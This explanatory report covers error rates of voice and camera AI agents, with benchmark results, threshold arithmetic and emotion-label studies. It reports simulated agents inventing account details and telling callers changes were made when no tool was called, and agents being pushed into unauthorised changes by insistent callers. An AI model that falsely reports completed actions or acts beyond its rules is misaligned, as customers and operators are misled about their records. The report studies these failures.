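# Safety and reliability of AI agents that act on voice, video and sensor input in customer service and surveillance

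## How these agents work and how their errors are counted

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions as well as producing answers. In customer service, agents answer the phone, talk with callers and change records in a company's database. In surveillance, they watch camera feeds, and some sound alarms or speak to people through a loudspeaker. These agents are multimodal, meaning they take in more than one kind of input, such as speech, images, text or door-sensor readings. Many newer agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Developers have extended these models from text to sound and pictures. Banks already route card requests through voice agents, and clinics use them for intake and reminders, according to *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which presents a test suite for comparing such agents.

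Speech and video are harder to interpret than typed text, and an agent can act on a misinterpretation before anyone has checked it. A chatbot's mistake usually appears on the screen, where the user can question it. When a phone agent mishears a house number, the bank may post the new card to a stranger, and nobody notices until the customer reports that it hasn't arrived.

### Four steps from signal to action

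An agent goes from signal to action in four steps: it senses, interprets, decides and acts. The signal might be a caller telling her bank that she has moved to 15 Alder Court, or video from a car park camera of a man with something dark in his hand.

Sensing turns sound or light into data. An ordinary phone line carries only part of the range of the human voice, and noise from a passing lorry may drown out a syllable. "Fifteen" and "fifty" differ by little more than a faint consonant and the stress, so they are easy to confuse. In car park footage, an object may fill only a few dozen pixels, which darkness and video compression blur. Any detail lost during sensing is missing from every later step. A voice agent can ask a caller to repeat what she said, but a camera can't record a better view of an object in a man's hand unless he turns towards it.

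During interpretation, the agent works out what the data means. It might recognise the words "fifty Alder Court" and a request to change an address, or mislabel a phone as a handgun. Addresses are hard to recognise accurately. Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceCodeBench*, ran 19 speech recognisers on recordings of people dictating deliberately, and the median system recovered a postal address exactly in 55% of cases. The recognisers had no list of real addresses to check against, though a bank could supply one. The agent also has to interpret more than the caller's words. Guidance on elder fraud, for example, treats a second voice coaching the caller as a red flag. But *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) compared 28 voice systems on calls where the sound should have changed the action, and found that all 28 leaned towards acting on the words instead.

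Next the agent decides whether to save the address, read it back first, or hand the call to a human employee. In *Voice Agents*, a review of the field, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the point where a reading that the system could still revise becomes a stored record, a plan or a command ready to run the "commitment boundary". Agents issue such commands through tools, which are functions in the company's software. *From Text to Voice* (2026) sorts the possible mistakes: calling a tool when none was needed or failing to call one when it was, calling the wrong tool, leaving out or inventing fields, and putting the wrong content in the right field. In *SpeechGym* (2026), a simulated training ground for voice agents by Fan, Li and colleagues, an insistent caller could get the agent to make a change that the rules did not authorise. For the camera, the decision may be a single comparison between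 a score and a threshold. The detector gave "handgun" a score of 0.83, and the operator had set the system to report anything above 0.80.

Then the agent acts. At the bank, it runs the address-change command and tells the caller that the change has gone through. Even after three faultless steps, the command can fail or the saved record can differ from the spoken confirmation, so OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* advises checking both. In the car park, the system notifies a guard, starts a siren or calls the police. Once a police car is on its way, the mistake is harder to undo than a wrong address, which the bank can correct the next day.

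The effect of a speech recognition error depends a good deal on which word is wrong. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026; ASR is automatic speech recognition) altered the transcripts of 210 requests one word at a time and gave the original and altered versions to the same language model. Changing a function word, such as "the" to "a", cut the share of correct commands by 2.9 percentage points. Changing a number cut it by 21.9 points, and changing a negation by 25.7. In nearly half of the cases where the change made the command wrong, the command had the right form but the wrong value. The model was small by current standards, and a stronger one might be less affected by the harmless edits, but no model can recover a spoken "15" from a transcribed "50" if it has only the transcript.

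Once an agent has misheard a value, much depends on whether a later step can reject it. In the simulated calls of Fan and colleagues, the agent would choose the right tool, enter a misheard value, get an error from the database, and repeat the same request until it ran out of steps, so the failure was visible. A database has nothing to compare a new address with, so it would accept a misheard "50 Alder Court" just as it would have accepted the correct "15 Alder Court", provided that both addresses exist.

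Agents pass on misread images in much the same way. If a system describes a blurry image as "man holding handgun", the next program in the chain receives that description with no indication that the image was unclear. *Risk vs. Reward*, an article in *Security Management*, a magazine for security professionals, ranks this compounding of errors over successive actions as perhaps the biggest risk specific to agents.

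### Cascades, speech-to-speech models and full duplex

Many voice agents are cascades of separate parts. Speech recognition transcribes what the caller says, a language model reads the transcript and decides what to do, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. A developer can inspect the transcript, see where an error came in and put checks between the parts. According to Xu and colleagues, however, delays add up, errors pass from part to part, and the transcript loses tone and overlapping speech. The language model therefore doesn't receive the coached caller's hesitation.

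A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound without a separate transcription step, although other services may still run the tools. It can keep the hesitation, but the result from the 28 systems suggests that it may not use it. It is also harder to audit, because there may be no intermediate text showing whether the model interpreted the number as fifteen or fifty.

Full duplex means that the system can listen and speak at the same time. Simpler systems wait for a silence and treat it as the end of the caller's turn. With full duplex, the caller can interrupt with a correction such as "no, fifteen", which should help. But it also makes a new kind of mistake possible, because a system that starts work while the caller is still talking may send the command before the correction arrives. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026), a survey of 136 works, notes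 that stopping the agent's voice does not necessarily stop the command.

Current products mix these designs. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (10 September 2026) announced a full-duplex model with telephone support. The model handles the conversation and delegates harder reasoning and actions to other models and tools. Negi and colleagues conclude that architecture constrains how a company can deploy an agent but does not determine how well the agent performs.

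### Alerts, descriptions and actions

On the surveillance side, three kinds of system share the market, and they differ in what a misreading can set off.

An alert system is a detector whose only action is to notify people when its score passes a threshold. The loitering detector from Axis, a camera maker, sends an alarm when a person or vehicle moves around inside an area for too long, and has filters to ignore swaying foliage and small animals. In February 2026, Verkada (2026), a company that sells cameras and alarms, announced compound alerts, which go out only when several conditions hold at once, such as someone crossing a restricted line without a hard hat.

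A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text, so it can describe or judge a scene that nobody built a special detector for. Typically, software cuts the feed into clips of a few seconds, picks a handful of frames from each, shrinks them to a size the model accepts and sends them with a question, such as "Is anyone here holding a weapon? Answer yes or no, then describe the object." The model converts the frames into numerical codes, processes these alongside the words of the question and writes its answer. It can miss an object that appears only between two sampled frames or becomes too small to recognize when the frames are shrunk, and a question that mentions a weapon may make the model more likely to report one. Since the output is text, a developer who wants a threshold has to ask the model for a rating or use the probability it gave to the word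 "yes". Verkada's February announcement included incident summaries, a use of this kind in which AI writes descriptions of saved video for a report. An error in a summary doesn't trigger an alarm, but it may mislead the investigator who reads it.

An agent acts through tools. Verkada's clearest example is a product that speaks to intruders by itself. The company introduced it in November 2025 and opened it to customers generally on 12 February 2026, according to Verkada's *AI-Powered Deterrence Now in Public Beta with New Capabilities* (2026). Verkada's setup guide, *Configure AI-Powered Deterrence*, describes the sequence. About three seconds after a camera detects a person in a marked area, a loudspeaker plays a message that the customer has written. If the person stays, AI composes up to two more messages, which can mention the person's appearance; one sample begins "Hey you, with the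 red hoodie and backpack". If that fails, the system raises an alarm, which the customer can configure to start a siren, bring in a live operator, notify security staff or send the police. The voice changes at random between incidents so that the warnings seem to come from a human guard.

Other companies sell similar equipment. Government Technology describes camera units from LVT that address people by their clothing and decide whether to bring in a human. These accounts all describe what the products do when they work as designed, and none gives an error rate. A phone agent that can change customer records belongs in the same class as the talking camera, because it too changes something in the world.

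### Measures of error

A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of something that is not there. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to report something that is. Four ratios build on these counts:

- Recall is the share of real events that the system reports.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it reports.
- Precision is the share of its reports that are correct.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

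The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A detector with perfect precision that finds a tenth of the events has an F1 of 18%, although its precision and recall have an ordinary average of 55%. Ray and Barres (2026) give a less extreme example in *τ-Elicitation*, a test of how well voice agents collect names, addresses and similar details from simulated callers. They used an AI judge to flag places where an agent's speech departed from its intended text. On a sample of 60 utterances, the judge had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.75, for an F1 of 0.77.

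An F1 score measures only the part of the task it is calculated for. Negi and colleagues examined one published report on a voice system that had an F1 of 82.5% for choosing the right tool but got the whole command exactly right 33.0% of the time. Of the 91 evaluation studies in their tables, 13 checked the resulting state of the outside system or the log of executed actions.

Recall, precision and F1 all depend on a chosen threshold, but AUC, the area under the curve, does not. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area beneath it equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen event above a randomly chosen non-event, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Wang and colleagues used AUC to evaluate a model that predicted which transcription errors would spoil a command. The AUC was 0.73 when the model used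 a marker for whether an error affected an important word, and 0.78 when it also used the kind of word, such as a number or a name. The second version therefore ranked a harmful error above a harmless one about 78% of the time. AUC does not show where to set the threshold or how many reports will be correct.

The usual measure for agents that carry out whole tasks is pass@1, the share of tasks completed correctly on a single attempt. It makes agents look more reliable than they are over a series of tasks. If failures are independent, an agent with a pass@1 of 90% has only about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of completing eight tasks in a row.

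An agent's failures on repeated runs of the same task are only partly independent. Ray and Barres ran one OpenAI voice model three times through the same 200 tasks, with instructions that prescribed spelling and read-back, and it passed 74.5%, 75.5% and 77.0% of them. If each run's failures had fallen on tasks at random, the model would have passed about 43% of the tasks all three times. It actually passed 51.5%, because some tasks were reliably easy. Even so, it passed 86 of the 200 tasks in at least one run and failed them in another. When the researchers replaced two of the repeats with noisier and more interrupted calls, the share it passed all three times fell to 38.5%.

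### Rare events and the choice of threshold

The events that surveillance systems look for hardly ever happen, a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise in customer calls. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common an event is among everything the system examines.

Suppose that a system examines 1,000,000 ten-second clips a day, the output of about 116 cameras. Ten of the clips show a real weapon, which is a high number for most places. If the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it reports 9 of the 10 weapons and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless clips.

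| | System reports a weapon | System reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clip shows a weapon (10) | 9 | 1 |
| Clip shows no weapon (999,990) | about 1,000 | about 998,990 |

Precision is 9 ÷ (9 + 1,000), or about 0.9%. Roughly one report in 112 is correct. In general, with recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is one in 100,000, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For half of the reports to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of about 110, to about 9 in a million.

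The same detector scores very well on other measures. It classifies 99.9% of clips correctly, although a system that never reported anything would classify 99.999% correctly. Its precision would also be 99.9% on a test set in which half of the clips show weapons. A precision figure from a balanced test is therefore almost useless for a car park until someone recalculates it for the car park's base rate.

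If a thousand false alarms a day is too many, the operator can raise the threshold. The detector then reports only what it scores very highly, so it misses more weapons. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example, but the same trade-off applies to any detector whose scores for weapons and harmless objects overlap.

| Threshold | Weapons reported | Weapons missed | False alarms a day | Precision |
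|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 4 | 50 | 10.7% |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Lax | 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one finds three more weapons and adds 950 false alarms, or about 317 for each extra weapon. Moving from middle to lax finds the last weapon and adds another 9,000 false alarms. Whether 317 false alarms per weapon is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. A false alarm that only marks a clip for storage does almost no harm. If alarms lock a school's doors or send armed police without a person checking first, hundreds of innocent people face that response for each extra weapon found.

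Acting on a report makes sense if *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *p* is the chance that the report is correct, *M* is the harm that acting prevents if it is correct, and *F* is the harm that acting does if it is not. At the middle threshold, the average report has a *p* of 0.9%, so *M* has to be about 111 times *F*. Sounding a siren may meet this condition even when an armed response does not.

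One system may therefore need a separate threshold for each action it can take. In one setup that Verkada recommends, a person's presence starts spoken warnings, and a minute of loitering in the same area raises the alarm. Even the warnings can cause problems, since the system may order a night-shift worker to leave her own workplace. For sites where staff come and go, the company suggests starting the warnings only after someone has loitered outside for 15 seconds.

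Voice agents involve a milder form of the same choice, which is how much doubt about a value should trigger a read-back. In the tests by Ray and Barres, instructions that prescribed spelling and read-back raised every system's success rate and lengthened calls by 21 to 28 seconds. There is good reason to take that extra time when a bank is about to post a card to 15 Alder Court, but not when a caller only wants to know when the branch closes.

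## Benchmarks of voice agents on simulated customer calls

A misheard word does no damage if the agent corrects it before the call ends. To measure how often that happens, researchers have to test whole calls and check whether the customer's records are right at the end. They simulate the calls, with one AI system playing the customer and another the company's agent, because testing with real customers would put their accounts at risk. In two such tests from 2026, nearly every agent failed more than half of its calls.

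### How a simulated call works

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark of 278 customer-service tasks: 114 in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 in telecom. Three of its four authors work at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The tasks come from an older benchmark for text agents. Each task includes a private script for the caller, a database of customer records, tools for changing the records, a policy for the agent to follow, and the correct final state of the database.

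In one retail task the caller is Mei Patel, a fictional customer who has ordered a 1,000-piece jigsaw that is too hard for her child. She wants to swap it for the easiest one. She also wants to correct her mistyped address on her profile and orders, but she can't remember which email address she signed up with.

A language model plays the caller, Mei Patel. It reads the script and the conversation so far and writes her next line, including "um"s and spelled-out letters. A speech synthesiser reads the line aloud in one of several accents. Software then adds background noise from a busy street, chatter or television news, with a car horn or a barking dog about once a minute. It also muffles a fifth of her utterances, drops about 2% of the sound to simulate a bad connection, and compresses the rest to telephone quality. The call advances in 200-millisecond slices, and both sides can speak in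 the same slice. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt, and a separate check decides whether she should murmur "mm-hmm". Ray and colleagues call this the realistic condition. In the clean condition, callers have American accents, never interrupt and have no background noise.

After the call, a program compares the database with the correct final state. Mei Patel's task requires four changes: the address on two orders, the address on her profile, and the jigsaw. The agent passes only if all four are right and it has told her what she needed to know.

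Some researchers compare the log of tool calls with a prescribed list instead. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026), from the customer-service software company Sprinklr, does this and describes how it can go wrong. In one script, the caller is supposed to ask about exchanging two products and drop one of them at the last minute. In one run the caller dropped it early, so the agent never looked it up, and the program recorded a failure because that lookup was on the list. Checking the final records avoids this mistake, but it can't detect that an agent made the right change without asking the customer first.

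VAmoS Energy, which simulates the billing line of an electricity company, checks both words and actions. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, ran it in September 2026. A call passes if it meets three conditions:

- The agent neither opens nor reveals the account before it has verified the caller.
- It makes exactly the expected changes, in order and with the right values.
- It meets the task's other requirements, such as reading an email address aloud before switching on paperless bills.

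An AI grader evaluates the transcript and the log of tool calls. All the authors work for Veris AI, which developed the simulation platform, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

### Completion rates

Ray and colleagues tested speech-to-speech models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all released between December 2025 and February 2026. For comparison, they used the scores of two text models, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, on typed versions of the same tasks. Of the two text models, only GPT-5 is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through intermediate steps before it answers. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

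| | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 81 | 83 | 90 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1, text | 76 | 53 | 34 | 54 |
| xAI, clean audio | 48 | 46 | 58 | 51 |
| OpenAI, clean audio | 71 | 48 | 28 | 49 |
| Google, clean audio | 45 | 28 | 20 | 31 |
| xAI, realistic audio | 39 | 36 | 40 | 38 |
| OpenAI, realistic audio | 45 | 40 | 21 | 35 |
| Google, realistic audio | 30 | 30 | 18 | 26 |

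The voice agents passed 31–51% of tasks on clean audio and 26–38% on realistic audio. In two pooled runs of the retail tasks, pass rates were 13 percentage points lower on realistic audio than on clean audio for Google and xAI, and 25 points lower for OpenAI. None of the three drops is likely to be due to chance.

These scores went out of date quickly. According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, an update on the benchmark, the best voice score rose from 30% for an OpenAI model of August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. Most of the rise came in the last two months, with a speech-to-speech model that reasons before it answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis also ran τ-Voice and got 52.1% for the same xAI model, according to besthub.dev's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*. The 15-point difference between two runs of one model makes small differences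 between models hard to trust. Still, both scores are well above March's best score of 38%.

Artificial Analysis has since moved to a second version of the benchmark. A model's set-up also affects its score. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 runs with extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool calls to another model, according to a note on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*.

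In VAmoS Energy, Meyer and colleagues ran 14 systems through 100 tasks three times each, for 4,200 calls, and excluded 402 calls affected by faults in the test. Task completion ranged from 17.3% for a cascade running GPT-4.1 mini to 44.7% for Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0. Gemini 3.8 Live (40.1%) and GPT-Live-1 (39.2%) came next, but the top three scores were too close for a firm ranking. The six systems that used GPT-4.1 mini as their language model scored between 17.3% and 36.4%, so speech recognition, timing and other components matter a good deal.

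The scores are low partly because the researchers made the test difficult. They combined single requests into 2,008 possible calls, used trial runs to estimate which would be hardest, and chose 100 difficult ones. In those trials, a reference agent had completed 94 of 112 calls with a single request. Grok's 44.7% therefore does not estimate the share of an electricity company's ordinary calls that it could handle.

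Each caller had two to four requests. Agents completed 56.3% of the calls with two requests, 34.9% of those with three and 23.8% of those with four. This is a steeper fall than if every request had the same independent chance of success. In that case, 56.3% for two requests would mean about 75% for each, which gives 42% for three and 32% for four. The groups contain different tasks, which may account for some of the difference, but Meyer and colleagues also observed that when a caller raised her next request, agents could forget a change she had already confirmed.

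In 99.0% of graded calls, the agents stayed out of the account until they had verified the caller, though an agent that never verified anyone would also pass this check. They made exactly the right changes in only 54.8% of graded calls. Every system failed three tasks in which the customer owed nothing on her bill but had missed an instalment of a separate payment plan. The account tool returned a balance of zero, which covered only the bill, and the agents repeated it without looking up the plan, an error that better speech recognition would not have prevented.

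### Noise, accents and interruptions

Ray and colleagues repeated the retail tasks with one difficulty of realistic audio at a time to measure the effect of each. In the table, "turn-taking" covers interruptions, "mm-hmm"s, coughs and remarks to other people in the room.

| Pass@1 on retail tasks (%) | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 45 | 71 | 48 |
| With noise | 40 | 67 | 46 |
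| With accents | 44 | 60 | 30 |
| With turn-taking | 33 | 57 | 52 |
| With all three | 30 | 45 | 39 |

On average, accents lowered scores by 10 points, turn-taking by 7 and noise by 4, but the agents differed widely. Accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 points and that of Google's by only 1. Each figure is based on 114 tasks and has a standard error of four to five points. Chance could easily explain why xAI's model did slightly better with interruptions than without them, or why its score fell more with accents alone than with all three difficulties together. Chance is less likely to explain a fall from 48% to 30%.

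In VAmoS Energy, call completion varied greatly with the kind of background sound. The rate was 41.4% when the noise came from a street and 38.7% when there was none, but it dropped to 27.4% when people were chatting in a café and to 8.6% when a television was playing. Nine of the 14 systems completed fewer than 5% of the television calls. The logs show agents mistaking the broadcast for the caller, answering it, or breaking off their own replies. Settings explain some of this, because VAmoS Energy ran OpenAI's Realtime models without noise reduction and switched off noise removal on the voice platform Vapi. τ-Voice also included chatter or television news behind some callers, but noise reduced performance far less. The two tests set the volume in different ways and used different models, so they don't show how loud a television has to be to make a call fail.

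The television results reflect a wider difficulty. An agent has to answer the caller promptly and stop when she interrupts, yet it must ignore a cough, an "mm-hmm" or a "hold on" that she says to somebody else. None of the three models in τ-Voice did both well on realistic audio:

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's turns that got an answer | 100% | 81% | 91% |
| Interruptions for which the agent stopped talking | 100% | 56% | 75% |
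| Caller's turns on which the agent cut in | 14% | 21% | 84% |
| "Mm-hmm"s that it correctly talked through | 2% | 85% | 93% |
| Remarks to others that it correctly ignored | 10% | 45% | 21% |

OpenAI's model never left a caller waiting in silence, but any sound could stop it mid-sentence. The other two models could mostly tell an "mm-hmm" from a real interruption, but they reacted to more than half of the remarks the caller made to other people. Training can reduce this fault. Alibaba's technical report *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a model that responded to background speech in 13% of test cases, compared with 73% for the previous version.

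Real speakers also hesitate and change their minds, which synthetic speech imitates only roughly. For *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 people making 100 requests into everyday microphones, including their pauses and false starts. Six systems carried out between 41% and 60% of the requests correctly. Requests with corrections, such as "New York, actually, make that Boston", were among the hardest. The best system handled 58.8% of them and a cascade 17.6%. Only 21 of the scenarios contain a correction, so a single recording shifts these percentages by about five points, but the gap between the two systems is much larger.

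Lin and colleagues also measured how often a system called a tool before the speaker had finished. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime did so 10.8% of the time and Grok 41.6%. Searching for flights early is harmless and saves a few seconds, but booking early could send the customer to the wrong city. Waiting, however, delays the answer. The cascade responded to every request but took 10.1 seconds on average to deliver the answer, whereas Gemini Live 3.1 took 4.3 seconds but did not respond to 22 of the 100 requests.

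### Failures that the caller does not notice

Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls to see what had gone wrong. They chose tasks that two text models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, had passed but most voice agents failed even on clean audio, and tasks that most voice agents passed on clean audio but failed on realistic audio. Two reviewers then looked for the first critical error in each failed call. They blamed the simulated caller for 14 failures and the agent for 77:

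| Agent's first critical error | Calls |
|---|---|
| Reasoning or procedure | 29 |
| Wrong transcription | 26 |
| Invented information | 12 |
| No response to the caller | 5 |
| Call ran past the ten-minute limit | 5 |

Authentication was the most common obstacle. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and they couldn't do anything else without finding the account. But mistakes in reasoning or procedure were slightly more common than mistakes in transcription, so perfect speech recognition would have prevented only some of these failures.

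Several errors combined in Mei Patel's call, which Google's model answered. Before she had given any contact details, the agent searched for an account under "pat.doe@example.com", an address it had made up. After she spelled her name, it found her account and corrected the address on her profile. She asked it to correct her orders too. The agent offered to change one of them, she agreed, and it told her that it had updated the shipping address, but it had not called the tool. It also had not exchanged the jigsaw, although she had said "Yes, please" to a 500-piece one. It made only one of the four changes. She thanked it and ended the call after three minutes, and could not have known that her parcel would go to the wrong house.

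In VAmoS Energy, the simulated caller declared its goal met in 2,072 calls, but the grader failed 1,122 of them (54.2%). The caller hears "your payment is recorded" but can't see whether the agent recorded it. Not all of the failed calls involved a false claim, since an agent also failed if it left out a required figure or skipped a required read-back. Some verdicts were also wrong. Meyer and colleagues rechecked 116 suspicious ones, found 43 wrongly failed calls and one wrongly passed call, and removed the errors they confirmed. A more representative sample of 72 calls contained no wrong verdicts, so the remaining errors are unlikely to change the result much. The 54.2% is best read as an upper limit on how often a satisfied caller had received a false assurance, in calls that the researchers had picked for their difficulty.

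Other evidence suggests that pleasant calls are not always successful. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* ranks voice systems by Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, and also lists each system's task success rate. A version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live ranked first with a success rate of 74.6%, while Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 ranked ninth with 94.7%. A company that judges its phone agent by customer ratings could therefore choose one that makes more mistakes. A text message that the company's software generates from the saved record would be a better safeguard, because the customer would see if it still had the old address.

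Asking before acting would catch some errors earlier, but agents don't reliably ask at the right moments. Purwar and Choudhary had two AI judges score conversations on 12 measures, including whether the agent asked for confirmation when needed. Both judges gave agents low scores on this measure and judged many of their questions unnecessary.

An agent that is stuck can also transfer the call to a person. In VAmoS Energy no task required a transfer, but agents transferred 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones. The angry callers were terse and grew more forceful when the agent misunderstood them, though their instructions didn't tell them to ask for a supervisor. The two groups differed in wording as well as tone, so the result doesn't show that the agents recognised anger in a voice. Agents completed a similar share of angry and calm calls (30.4% and 27.8%), but the two groups had different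 tasks. An unnecessary transfer takes up an employee's time, but it is a much less serious mistake than telling a customer that a payment has gone through when it hasn't.

### Why measures of the text-to-voice gap disagree

The best voice agent scored 51% on clean audio, compared with 85% for GPT-5 on text. This gap can't be attributed only to the switch from text to voice, because the models differ and GPT-5 reasoned before it answered. GPT-4.1, which does not reason first, scored 54% on text, three points above the best voice agent.

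The three-point difference is also misleading because it averages very different results. xAI's voice model scored 28 points below GPT-4.1 in retail and 7 below in airline tasks, but 24 above it in telecom. Having to process speech can't explain a 24-point gain, so the underlying models must differ in ability, and the comparison mixes that difference with the effect of speech.

To isolate the effect of speech, researchers have to give the same model the same task in text and in speech. *From Text to Voice*, by a team at the business-phone company Dialpad, did this with three models and found much smaller gaps, of 1.8 to 4.8 points. GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model that Ray and colleagues tested, fell from 64.0% on text to 59.2% on synthetic speech. In 54% of the cases it got right only in text, the model chose the right tool and fields for the spoken version but entered a wrong value. In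 another 37%, it made the wrong decision about whether to use a tool.

Each test covered a single step, in which the model received the conversation so far and one new request and had to produce the right command. It didn't have to get a caller to spell a name, cope with interruptions or remember a second request. Small losses compound over a whole call. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 59.2 on speech and 64.0 on text, a ratio of 92.5%. If a call had eight such steps and the losses were independent, the model would complete only about 54% as many calls by voice as by text (0.925^8). This is only an illustration, but it shows that a gap of five points per step is compatible with a gap of thirty points per call.

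The choice of speech recogniser also affects agents' scores. *Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer on spoken instructions, which are often long and full of file names. One agent scored 40.8% both when it received the original text and when Google's Gemini transcribed a synthetic recording of the instructions. With Parakeet, a dedicated speech recogniser, it scored 24.2%. On a second set of tasks, with shorter instructions recorded by real people, a different agent scored 61.8% from text and 55.4–58.9% from speech, depending on the recogniser.

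*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* reports the highest score on any version of τ-Voice, 82.0% for Alibaba's own model. Alibaba's researchers used an easier version of the test, in which the two sides take strict turns and the model answers in text, and they warn against comparing the result with official scores. The easier format explains only part of the gap between 82.0% and scores on the full version. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 43.8% on Alibaba's version, and Artificial Analysis reportedly measured it at 39.8% on the full one, although the first run used a low reasoning setting and the second a high one.

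Alibaba's training method may explain more. Alibaba trained its model by reinforcement learning in simulated service desks that, like those in τ-Voice, had tools, written policies, databases and scripted customers. It removed training text that overlapped with the test, but practice in the same format can still raise a test score by more than it improves work on real calls. The result suggests that a model can understand spoken requests and act on them nearly as well as the best text models, at least when it doesn't have to manage the timing of a live conversation.

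### What simulated callers and synthetic accents cannot show

The accents in τ-Voice come from a speech synthesiser that follows written descriptions of five people, and the descriptions cover more than accent. The man from Dhaka speaks slowly and sounds far away. The woman from Sichuan talks fast and seems distracted, and the woman from Maharashtra is hurried, with faint room noise behind her. One of the five is an American in her eighties. xAI's model lost 18 points on these voices, but distance, pace or age may have contributed to the drop as well as accent. Each background also has only one synthetic voice, so the test can't show how the model would handle the range of real speakers from a place such as Dhaka. Ray and colleagues call the accent results "indicative rather than definitive". Recordings of real speakers would give stronger evidence, but few benchmarks use them. Negi and colleagues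 found real human speech in five of 21 benchmarks that test an agent's tool calls or the outcome of its tasks.

Simulated callers also behave differently from customers. Those in τ-Voice are more patient than real people and have perfect memories, and the company's tools respond instantly. The callers read a transcript of the agent's words instead of listening, so they can't mishear the agent. In VAmoS Energy, the researchers discarded 305 calls because the caller departed from the script by skipping a request, volunteering a figure or hanging up. Vapi accounted for 85 of these, because its agent filled pauses with stock phrases while a tool was running and the caller hung up despite instructions to wait. Real customers might have hung up too, but only data from real calls can show how many would.

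The simulated company can also be unrealistic. The identity check in VAmoS Energy accepted names that sounded roughly like the right one, and 336 passing calls depended on this. If all of these had failed, completion across the 4,200 calls would have fallen from 27% to 19%. A stricter check would stop more impostors but also reject more genuine customers whose names the agent had misheard.

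## Studies of emotion recognition from voices and faces

A tester can check the address an agent saved against the caller's script, but has no comparable way to check whether a real caller was angry. Meyer and colleagues, who found that agents transferred angry callers more often than calm ones, knew which callers were angry because they had written the instructions. With real people, researchers usually play the recording to listeners and ask what emotion they hear. Most accuracy figures in this field therefore show how often a system agrees with listeners or viewers, who may be wrong about what the person felt.

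### How researchers label emotions

MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast clips, is commonly used to test emotion recognition in spontaneous speech. At least five online raters hear each clip and choose anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt, neutral or "other", according to *EMO-SUPERB* (2024). The emotion with the most votes becomes the label. Raters also score each clip on seven-point scales, such as arousal (calm to active) and valence (negative to positive). The collection uses the average score on each scale, according to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026).

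*Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports that raters did not agree on an emotion label for 19.4% of the clips in MSP-Podcast. The figure was 25% in IEMOCAP, an older collection in which actors perform scripted and improvised scenes.

Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

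A kappa of 1 means raters always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. The same paper reports a kappa of 0.23 for MSP-Podcast. If chance would make two raters agree on a quarter of the clips, they agree on about 42% (0.25 + 0.23 × 0.75). The paper reports 0.48 for IEMOCAP, but *Style Amnesia* (2025) reports 0.27 for the same recordings, so the level of agreement is uncertain.

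Raters agree much more when the choices are few and distinct. In *Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), three raters sorted speech into angry, calm and panicked with a kappa of 0.86. In *VoiceNet* (2026), which covers 40 emotions, three experts judged whether a named emotion was present in a clip and were unanimous 32.7% of the time. They were unanimous on 68% of the clips for gratitude and 24% for teasing. Raters also tend to disagree more about rarer emotions than common ones, as five people did when they relabelled samples from existing collections for *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026). This is a problem for a company that wants to find the few angry callers among many neutral ones.

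Disagreement among raters limits the score that any system can reach. If 60% of all listeners would call a clip angry and 40% would call it neutral, a panel of five random listeners would still return a majority for "neutral" about 32% of the time. A system that always gave the more popular answer would be marked wrong on almost a third of such clips. A call centre has to deal with callers who are hard to read, but test designers can leave out clips on which raters don't agree. The organisers of a 2025 competition did so, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025).

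Raters may also agree with each other and still differ from the person they are rating. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) describes an experiment in which 179 people played customers in typed chats. They were told they were chatting with a chatbot, but student workers wrote the replies and sometimes provoked them on purpose. Afterwards, each customer labelled the emotions in their own messages from one chat, and three outside raters labelled the same messages.

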